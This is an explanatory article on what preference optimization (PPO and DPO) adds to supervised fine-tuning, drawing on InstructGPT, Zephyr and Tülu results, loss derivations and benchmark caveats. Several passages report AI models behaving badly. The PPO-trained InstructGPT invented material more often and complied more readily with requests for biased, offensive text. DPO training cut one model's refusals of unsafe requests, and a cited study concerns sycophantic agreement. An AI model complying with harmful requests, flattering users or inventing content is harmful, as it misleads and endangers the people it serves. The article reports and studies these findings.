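# What preference optimization adds on top of supervised fine-tuning in language models

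## What do supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization each train a model to do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimization are stages in training chat models. Both build on a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). SFT trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference optimization, which usually follows SFT, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the other.

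OpenAI set the pattern for chat models with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on answers that hired labelers had written, then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train on the labelers' rankings of the models' answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train directly on comparisons between answers, without reinforcement learning. This method, DPO, spread quickly among open models.

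A preference stage is still common, though some pipelines now leave it out. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI, are trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model from November 2026 that was trained with a short DPO run before reinforcement learning. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), from the same month, goes straight from SFT to 200 steps of RLVR. It is therefore an open question what the preference stage contributes.

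### One prompt through the pipeline

The training of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that Hugging Face released in 2023, is easy to follow because the data and code are public. The example prompt here is "How do I clean my car?", which *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) mentions in connection with a fault the team had to fix.

Given that line, the pretrained model here, Mistral 7B, produces whatever might plausibly follow it on a webpage. That could be an answer or another question, since lines like this one often appear in lists of frequently asked questions.

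For SFT the team used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. After a first run over the whole collection, the model answered questions but tended to open with the disclaimer "I don't have personal experiences", even when the subject was washing a car. It also made capitalization errors. Both habits came from the data, so the team corrected the capitalization and filtered the dialogues down to about 200,000. In SFT generally, reproducing a tic in the example answers lowers the training loss just as reproducing the useful part does.

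The next stage needs preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Zephyr's pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four different models that GPT-4 rated on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The team chose the answer with the highest mean rating and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three, because always using the worst would have made the pairs less varied and the task easier. For the car question, a pair might contain a chosen answer that gives a clear sequence of steps and a rejected answer that lists products and omits the rinsing.

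InstructGPT's preference pairs came from human labelers, who each ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. Comparing every possible pair of answers in a ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The mathematics below allows for this disagreement by treating preferences as probabilistic.

Preference optimization raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The rejected answer adds information that supervised fine-tuning lacks, because examples to imitate cannot mark a way of answering as worse.

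Practitioners also distinguish pairs by where the answers come from. Answers are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from other models or from people. All of Zephyr's pairs are off-policy, as are many of OLMo 3's. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs combine an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built 96,911 off-policy pairs and 19,444 pairs they call on-policy from their SFT prompts. Only one of the two answers in each of these "on-policy" pairs comes from their own SFT checkpoint. The distinction is also a matter of degree. An answer from the SFT checkpoint is on-policy when DPO begins and becomes less so as the weights change,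 whereas PPO keeps sampling new answers throughout training.

### The loss functions

In this section, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, which is usually a large negative number. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.3, has a log-probability of about −120.

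SFT minimizes the negative log-probability of the example answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. The only way to lower this loss is to make the example answers more probable.

PPO needs something else, a score for any answer the model might produce, and a pile of comparisons does not supply one directly. A reward model fills the gap. Its usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

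$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. To train a reward model $r_\phi$, one minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over the collected pairs, with $y^+$ as the chosen answer and $y^-$ as the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

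Because only differences between scores matter, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues used this property for convenience, shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, but DPO makes much greater use of it.

With a reward model in hand, the preference stage in InstructGPT maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y) \big]$$

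Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under a reference model. The notation $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the answers are sampled from the current model. PPO samples an answer, scores it with the reward model, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting the size of each update.

The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint. Averaged over samples, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty has a practical purpose. The reward model learned from answers much like the SFT model's, and its scores mean little for text of a very different kind. A high $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to home, while a low one lets it chase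 the score. (InstructGPT's main version, PPO-ptx, adds a third term: ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text, to limit losses on other tasks.)

PPO takes more compute than DPO. In a comparison during Tülu 3's development, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one.

### How DPO follows from the penalised objective

DPO aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Fix one prompt, take any reward function $r$, and suppose the model could adopt any distribution $\pi$ over answers whatever. Define a particular distribution

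$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra then turns the penalised objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. The ideal result of the preference stage is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

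This does not yet help, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. The useful move is to turn the formula around and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward is $\beta$ times the log of a probability ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so when we substitute this expression the awkward term cancels. What remains contains two language models and no reward model. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, fit it to the pairs just as one would fit a reward model, and the result is the DPO loss:

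$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The Zephyr paper (Tunstall et al.) mistakenly gives the reward formula as $\beta$ times the ratio, without the logarithm. The training objective just below it includes the logarithms.

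The derivation shows that DPO and the penalised objective have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences and the network can represent $\pi^*$. A real training run stops long before any optimum, and its limited set of pairs includes almost none of the answers the model could give. A numerical example makes it easier to see what happens during training.

### A worked example

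The margin, $m$, is the quantity inside $\sigma$. It equals $\beta$ times the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start of training, minus $\beta$ times the change in the rejected answer's. The loss on one pair is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value Tunstall and colleagues used, and the SFT checkpoint gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −110. Before preference training, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Here are two possible results of training.

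| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability of chosen answer | −120 | −118 | −123 |
| Log-probability of rejected answer | −110 | −115 | −120 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7 | 0.1 × (−3 + 10) = 0.7 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.403 |

In outcome A, the chosen answer has become about seven times as likely as before. In outcome B, its probability has fallen to about a twentieth of what it was, yet the DPO loss is the same as in A. The SFT loss on the chosen answer would have risen in B, from 120 to 123. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, which widened in B because the rejected answer's probability fell even more.

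Several papers report outcome B. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven studies in connection with it. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected answers fell from −259 to −437. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same joint decline in Pythia-410M, another small model.

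The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers gain it. This is often harmless, as when the gain goes to a rewording of the chosen answer, but Razin and colleagues found cases where it was not. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. That setup is artificial, but they also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to pairs whose two answers have very similar representations inside the network, and removing those pairs largely prevented the damage.

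In both outcomes of the example, the model also still gives the rejected answer about twenty times the probability of the chosen one (−118 against −115 in A, −123 against −120 in B). This is possible because DPO measures progress from the reference model, which started with the rejected answer ten units ahead. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this as a negative target margin, where the reference favours the rejected answer and a model can reach a low loss while still ranking that answer higher. With our numbers, the chosen answer overtakes only when the margin passes 1.0 and the loss falls below 0.313. The training signal weakens along the way, because each update is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.33 at a margin of 0.7 and 0.27 at a margin of 1.0. This weighting concentrates training on pairs that the model does not yet separate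 well, and Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without it could make the model degenerate.

An answer's raw log-probability also depends on its length, since every extra token adds another negative number. Lambert and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its answer. This division puts their $\beta$ of 5 on a different scale from Zephyr's 0.1. For a 50-token answer, their method multiplies the log-ratio by 5/50, or 0.1, the same as Zephyr's.

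### The tests, and what a stage comparison can show

The obvious way to find out what the preference stage changed is to score the checkpoints from before and after it on the same tests and subtract the earlier scores from the later ones. These tests are used most often.

- AlpacaEval 1 has 805 single-turn questions. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the win rate, the share of questions on which the tested model's answer wins.
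- AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent and usually reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long.
- MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight areas, counting follow-up questions, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects.
- PopQA asks for facts about people, places and other entities, many of them obscure.
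- TruthfulQA asks questions that people tend to get wrong because of common misconceptions.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems.
- MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores depend on another model's judgement. The other benchmarks check responses against a known answer or a fixed rule, which makes them more reliable, though not perfectly so. Lambert and colleagues found that extracting the final answer from MATH solutions more leniently could raise a model's score by up to 10 points. Under strict extraction, a training stage that taught a model only the expected answer format could therefore appear to have taught it mathematics.

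A stage comparison holds the pretrained model, the SFT stage and the tests fixed. If the difference in test results is larger than chance would explain, something in the preference stage caused it. That may be all someone needs to know to decide whether to run the preference stage.

This is much weaker evidence about the method itself, because the preference stage adds more than a new loss function. Tülu 3's SFT stage used about 939,000 prompts and, for the 8-billion-parameter model, 192 hours of GPU time. That model's preference stage then added 271,409 pairs and another 80 hours. The new data included 65,530 prompts with constraints of the kind IFEval checks, a set the SFT stage had not used. If IFEval scores rise afterwards, the cause might be DPO or those prompts. InstructGPT's preference stage used even more computation relative to SFT. For its largest models, Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large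 Language Models*, quotes 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO-ptx, about twelve times as much.

Random variation and the choice of preference data also affect comparisons between the two stages. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with different random seeds, the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model stayed between 59.8 and 60.1 over five runs, but that of the 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 over three. A one-point gain in the average is therefore some evidence of improvement in the smaller model, but very little in the larger one. The team also chose its preference data partly for the average score on its development tests, which biases the comparison on those tests in favour of preference optimization. They kept a separate set of tests to check for this.

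A better experiment also trains a model on the new data without the preference loss. Tunstall and colleagues trained one copy of their SFT model for an epoch (a full pass through the data) with DPO on UltraFeedback, and another copy for an epoch with further SFT on the top-ranked answers from the same dataset. Rafailov and colleagues likewise included a model fine-tuned on the chosen answers alone. Comparing such a model with the preference-optimized one comes much closer to isolating what the rejected answers and the preference loss contribute. Comparing only the checkpoints before and after preference optimization measures the combined effect of the loss, the new data and the extra training.

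## What did PPO add to the supervised model in InstructGPT?

InstructGPT, from early 2022, is still the best-known comparison of a chat model with and without a preference stage. OpenAI trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all starting from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote most of the example answers, ranked the models' outputs and judged the finished models.

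Ouyang and colleagues used 12,725 prompts with example answers for SFT, 33,207 prompts with ranked answers for the reward model, and 31,144 prompts without human labels for PPO. Labelers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts. Customers of OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models, supplied 80% of the reward-model prompts and all of the PPO prompts. The test prompts also came from customers, but not from any whose prompts were in the training data. PPO therefore trained the model on the kind of prompt used in the test, which was much rarer in the SFT data.

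### How often labelers preferred the PPO model

The famous result is that labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. That figure measures SFT and PPO together, against an opponent with no training in following instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of the models in January 2022, has a good example. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 responds with more requests of the same sort, such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Putting a well-chosen set of examples in front of the prompt makes GPT-3 a stronger opponent, and InstructGPT's win rate then falls to 71%. (Two of the researchers held a competition to find the best such prefix, with an hour each.)

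Isolating PPO's effect requires comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model. The figure usually given for this comparison is a 73.4% win rate for InstructGPT, plus or minus 2 points. It appears once, in the introduction to the preprint, as a win rate against "our baseline", which elsewhere in the paper means the 175B SFT model. The paper's charts show PPO above SFT but don't print values, and Ouyang and colleagues left the 73.4% out of the published conference version.

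Other results in the preprint suggest that the 73.4% figure may be too high. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks, and the resulting models won 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the SFT baseline. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula, InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over that baseline would imply that it beats the FLAN model about 87% of the time and the T0 model about 88%. In direct comparisons, it beat them 78% and 79% of the time. Working backwards from those results gives a win rate over the SFT model of only about 60%. Human preferences need not obey the formula, so this doesn't refute the 73.4%, but I am much more confident that PPO improved on the SFT model than I am about the size of the improvement.

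A second group of labelers, who had not produced any of the training data, also preferred InstructGPT. They were hired from the same vendors but without a screening test, and they ranked the models in much the same way as the original labelers. Ouyang and colleagues also split the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the group left out. Both checks involved people doing the same paid job under similar instructions, so they are weaker evidence about users in general.

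### Hallucination, obedience and truthfulness

Labelers also answered specific questions about each output, and PPO did worse than SFT on whether answers contained invented material in tasks such as summarization, where they should use only the supplied text. With all model sizes combined, OpenAI's announcement reports invented material in 41.4% of answers from GPT-3, 7.8% from the SFT models and 17.2% from InstructGPT. (The paper reports 21% for InstructGPT.) The improvement over GPT-3 therefore came from SFT, and the models with PPO invented material more than twice as often as those with SFT alone.

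Answer length may be part of the reason. The example answers that labelers wrote for their own prompts had a median length of 18 tokens, and a model that has learned to answer briefly has fewer chances to make things up. The labeling instructions may also matter, because OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when it collected training data. It reversed that order for the final evaluation, and labelers still preferred InstructGPT overall.

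SFT again produced most of the improvement in how often answers used language suited to a customer assistant. The share of such answers rose from 81.1% for GPT-3 to 88.0% after SFT and 90.2% for InstructGPT.

The PPO models also attempted the right task and obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. The paper charts both ratings for the SFT models but doesn't print the values, so PPO's share of the gain is hard to state. RealToxicityPrompts gives some indirect evidence. In this test, a model continues the opening of a sentence and a program scores the result for toxicity. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, the 175B SFT model scored 0.199 and the PPO model 0.205, both below GPT-3's 0.233. When it asked for biased and offensive language, the SFT model scored 0.256 and the PPO model 0.427. PPO seems to have made the model follow instructions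 more closely, including those that most people would want it to refuse.

PPO's largest gain on an automatic test was on TruthfulQA. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, 27% of the 175B SFT model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 75% of the PPO model's. Much of the difference arose because the PPO model's true answers were more often informative. About 52% of the SFT model's answers were true, but nearly half of those were uninformative, while almost all of the PPO model's true answers were informative.

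The size of this gain depends heavily on the prompt. When the models were instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the SFT model scored 26% and the PPO model 38%. These scores came from trained classifiers, and two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out that the automatic metrics overstated PPO's gains, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Human judges found improvements over GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues call "small but significant". The preprint's summary says InstructGPT gives true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, which the conference version softens to "more often".

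### The alignment tax

The same models did worse than GPT-3 on several older language tests. OpenAI called this loss an alignment tax and worried that it would give people a reason to keep using models that are more capable but less aligned. The table shows scores out of 100 for the 175B models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
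| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that require counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

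SFT had already lowered benchmark scores relative to GPT-3, by about 4 points on SQuADv2 and 5 each on translation and HellaSwag. Plain PPO, without the pretraining updates of PPO-ptx, caused much larger drops, scoring 14 points below the SFT model on SQuADv2, 13 below on QuAC, and 8 or 9 below on DROP and translation.

On DROP, SFT's share of the performance loss depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. SFT caused no loss when examples were included. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1, so SFT accounted for most of the loss.

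The results also depended on model size. On SQuADv2 with worked examples, SFT lowered the 1.3B model's score by 12 points and the 6B model's by 8. Plain PPO then scored slightly higher than SFT at 1.3B and less than 2 points lower at 6B. The 14-point drop appeared only at 175B, where the gaps on DROP and translation were also widest. OpenAI could try only two learning rates at that size, so poor tuning is one possible explanation.

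Anthropic found the opposite pattern in a 2022 study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model built from people's preferences. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, Anthropic's smaller models did worse on standard tests after RLHF, while its 13B and 52B models improved on nearly all of them without any pretraining updates. The two companies used different models and data, so it is hard to say why their results differ, but Anthropic's results show that training a large model on preferences doesn't always cause a large alignment tax.

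### Why pretraining updates worked better than a stronger penalty

The pretraining term in PPO-ptx is

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\gamma$ is the term's weight, set to 27.8. For every answer that PPO sampled and scored, the model also trained on eight pieces of pretraining text.

PPO-ptx recovered most of what plain PPO had lost. At 175B parameters, it matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and beat it on HellaSwag, but remained about 3 points behind on translation and 2 behind on DROP. The SFT model is the more relevant comparison for the preference stage. PPO-ptx beat that model on SQuADv2, translation and HellaSwag, and trailed it by about 2 points on DROP and QuAC. Labelers liked PPO-ptx's answers about as much as plain PPO's.

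A simpler remedy would be to raise $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. The team tried this on the 1.3B model, using the pretrained GPT model as the reference. Even at a $\beta$ of 2, a hundred times the usual value, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the prompts used in PPO, so it does little to protect skills those prompts rarely require. Pretraining text involves a much wider range of skills.

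The pretraining updates did not fully prevent the alignment tax. When the team trained the 1.3B PPO-ptx model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The updates also doubled the training time, so a large part of PPO-ptx's compute, which was twelve times that of SFT, went toward avoiding the tax. Even so, SFT and PPO-ptx together took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

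### The SFT baseline was not PPO's starting point

PPO started from a different supervised model than the SFT baseline, so the difference between their scores is not a true before-and-after comparison. The SFT baseline trained on the example answers for 16 epochs, while PPO's starting model trained on them for two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues do not give test scores for that starting model.

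The SFT baseline was probably stronger than the model PPO started from, so the comparison probably understates PPO's effect on preferences. The team found that extra epochs of SFT improved human ratings, and it picked the final SFT models by their reward-model scores.

The table may also understate the alignment tax. Two epochs with some pretraining text should do less damage to older skills than 16 epochs without it, so PPO may have started from higher scores than the SFT column shows. The comparison between PPO and PPO-ptx avoids this problem because both started from the same kind of model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), a follow-up on a 3-billion-parameter model, also avoids it by measuring the tax against the checkpoint from which RLHF began.

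OpenAI also did not report results for a model trained to imitate the top-ranked answers, a control that Zephyr's team later ran. Ouyang and colleagues mention imitating a subset of the comparison data as future work. Some of PPO's gain may therefore come from the tens of thousands of customer prompts and the human rankings introduced with it.

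## What did DPO add in Zephyr and Tülu 2?

Zephyr and Tülu 2 came out within weeks of each other in late 2023 and made DPO the usual preference method for open models. Both teams used the same preference dataset and nearly the same DPO settings. Tunstall and colleagues trained a copy of Zephyr's SFT model to imitate the top-ranked answers, a control that InstructGPT lacked. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) scored Tülu 2 before and after DPO at three model sizes, on a wider range of tests.

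### The preference data

Both teams built their preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) took prompts from six public datasets. Four models answered each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to weak open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then rated the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

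Safety is not on that list. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 re-examination of the dataset, points out that whenever the more helpful answer is the less safe one, reducing the ratings to one chosen answer means choosing between helpfulness and safety.

Many of the DPO prompts came from the same collections as the SFT data. UltraFeedback includes 10,000 prompts from UltraChat, the source of Zephyr's SFT data. It also shares sources with Tülu 2's SFT data, such as ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. DPO therefore introduced fewer new kinds of prompts in these models than PPO did in InstructGPT.

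The Zephyr paper describes building its preference pairs from the mean of GPT-4's four ratings of each answer. Argilla, a company that makes data annotation tools, found that the dataset instead used an overall score that GPT-4 had given each answer while writing a critique of it. Argilla also found a bug that gave top scores to some answers with very negative critiques, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

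Switching to the mean ratings changed the chosen answer in about half of the pairs. Yet when Argilla repeated Zephyr's DPO stage with the new pairs, the resulting model, Notus, scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval 1 and 7.30 on MT-Bench, against Zephyr's 90.6% and 7.34. Zephyr's chat scores therefore did not depend much on which answer the dataset marked as best, perhaps because the two scoring methods differed mostly where several answers were about equally good.

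### Zephyr's four training runs

Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways to see what each stage contributed, running each stage for one epoch. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% ± 1.6 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% ± 1.2 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% ± 1.4 |
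| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% ± 1.2 |

Tunstall and colleagues write that adding DPO to SFT gave "a large increase" on both tests. The increase on AlpacaEval was 0.4 percentage points, or about three questions out of 805. This difference is far smaller than the standard error of either score, so the AlpacaEval result is no evidence that DPO helped.

The MT-Bench gain of 0.36 is more promising, but the paper gives no standard errors for that test. In *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 post in the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, discussed Zephyr runs with different numbers of epochs. They scored between about 7.0 and 7.3 on MT-Bench, and Lambert wrote that people often regard variations of that size as noise.

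DPO looks much better against the control, a model given further SFT on the top-ranked answers. That extra SFT lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 7 points, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. The paper's text describes it as having no impact, which doesn't fit the paper's table. The DPO model beat the control by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval and 0.8 on MT-Bench, although both had trained on the same chosen answers.

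One likely reason is that the chosen answer was only the best of four from a very mixed pool. If all four were worse than what the SFT model could write, imitating the best of them would make the model worse. DPO only needs the chosen answer to be better than the rejected one. A single run can't show whether imitation would also fail with stronger answers.

AlpacaEval 1 may also have been too easy to show DPO's effect, since the SFT model already beat the test's baseline model about 86% of the time. *SimPO* (2024), which introduces a variant of DPO, reports a rerun of Zephyr's recipe on harder tests. One epoch of DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 15.1% and the MT-Bench score from 6.3 to 7.3. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, the win rate rose from 1.3% to 10.4%. One epoch of DPO probably improved the original Zephyr model's answers too, in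 ways that AlpacaEval 1 missed.

Tunstall and colleagues compared Zephyr's scores on academic tests only with those of other developers' models, so their results don't show what DPO changed. In the rerun, DPO raised scores on two tests of commonsense and science questions by about 3 points each, but lowered MMLU from 60.1 to 58.5 and GSM8K from 28.1 to 21.8.

One of the paper's examples, which Tunstall and colleagues say they cherry-picked, makes DPO look more helpful for math than the loss on GSM8K suggests. The question asks for a company's total spending on software over two years if it spends $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. The SFT model answered $16,000 with no explanation. The DPO model worked through the years and correctly answered $12,000. Asked about a third year with spending halved again, it correctly gave $2,000 for that year, but then added $8,000, $4,000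 and $2,000 and got $12,000 instead of $14,000.

### Why DPO failed without SFT

The model trained with DPO alone did badly partly because it did not learn the chat format. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. On an MT-Bench question about what position you are in after overtaking the runner in second place, the DPO-only model gave the same correct answer as the model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, but it went on printing empty turn markers instead of stopping.

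The reason may lie in the DPO loss. The chosen and rejected answers end with the same marker, so DPO raises the marker's probability in the chosen answer and lowers it in the rejected one, and the two effects largely cancel out. SFT raises it in every example. Meta's Llama 3 team ran into a version of this problem even though it applied DPO after SFT. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team left formatting markers out of the DPO loss to make training more stable, because it hypothesized that tokens common to both answers create conflicting goals.

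Later results complicate this explanation. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, also trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback without SFT, and DPO again scored below SFT on MT-Bench. Two other preference methods, CPO and KTO, did about as well as SFT. CPO's loss includes an SFT term for the chosen answers, which would teach the format. KTO's loss has no such term. KTO learns from answers labeled individually as good or bad, and the end marker appears in both groups, so canceling can't fully explain DPO's low score.

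DPO's failure without SFT also seems to be specific to conversation. Saeidi and colleagues' DPO-only model scored 63.1 on MMLU, compared with 60.9 for the SFT model and 59.9 for the model trained with both. Tunstall and colleagues write that models without SFT cannot learn from feedback, but their table can't establish this because it gives no chat scores for the base Mistral 7B.

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), a small study, found a similar pattern in OPT-350M, a much smaller model. DPO alone did not beat SFT, but applying DPO after SFT improved on SFT alone. The training setup favored SFT, which ran for two epochs while DPO ran for one.

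### Longer training and overfitting

Hugging Face released a version of Zephyr trained with three epochs of DPO. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval, with a standard error of 1.0. That win rate is about 5 points above the SFT model's, or three times the standard error of the difference, so the AlpacaEval evidence for DPO in this paper comes from the longer run. The team tried one to three epochs of each stage and kept the combination with the best MT-Bench score, which probably inflated that score a little.

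AlpacaEval scores also depend on the judge, and the benchmark did not then specify a fixed version of GPT-4. When Ivison and colleagues scored Zephyr using the June 2023 version, they got 86.3%. The 4-point difference from Zephyr's reported score is almost as large as the gain from three epochs of DPO. Comparing AlpacaEval scores from different papers is therefore a poor way to judge a training stage.

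Three epochs was a surprising choice, because the model had badly overfitted after one. Its DPO accuracy on the training pairs reached 100% after the first epoch, meaning that in every pair the chosen answer had gained probability relative to the rejected one since training began. Zephyr's chat scores still held up, and its best MT-Bench result came after the third epoch, even though further training on memorized data often makes a model worse at everything else. However, models with more than one epoch of SFT got worse with longer DPO training.

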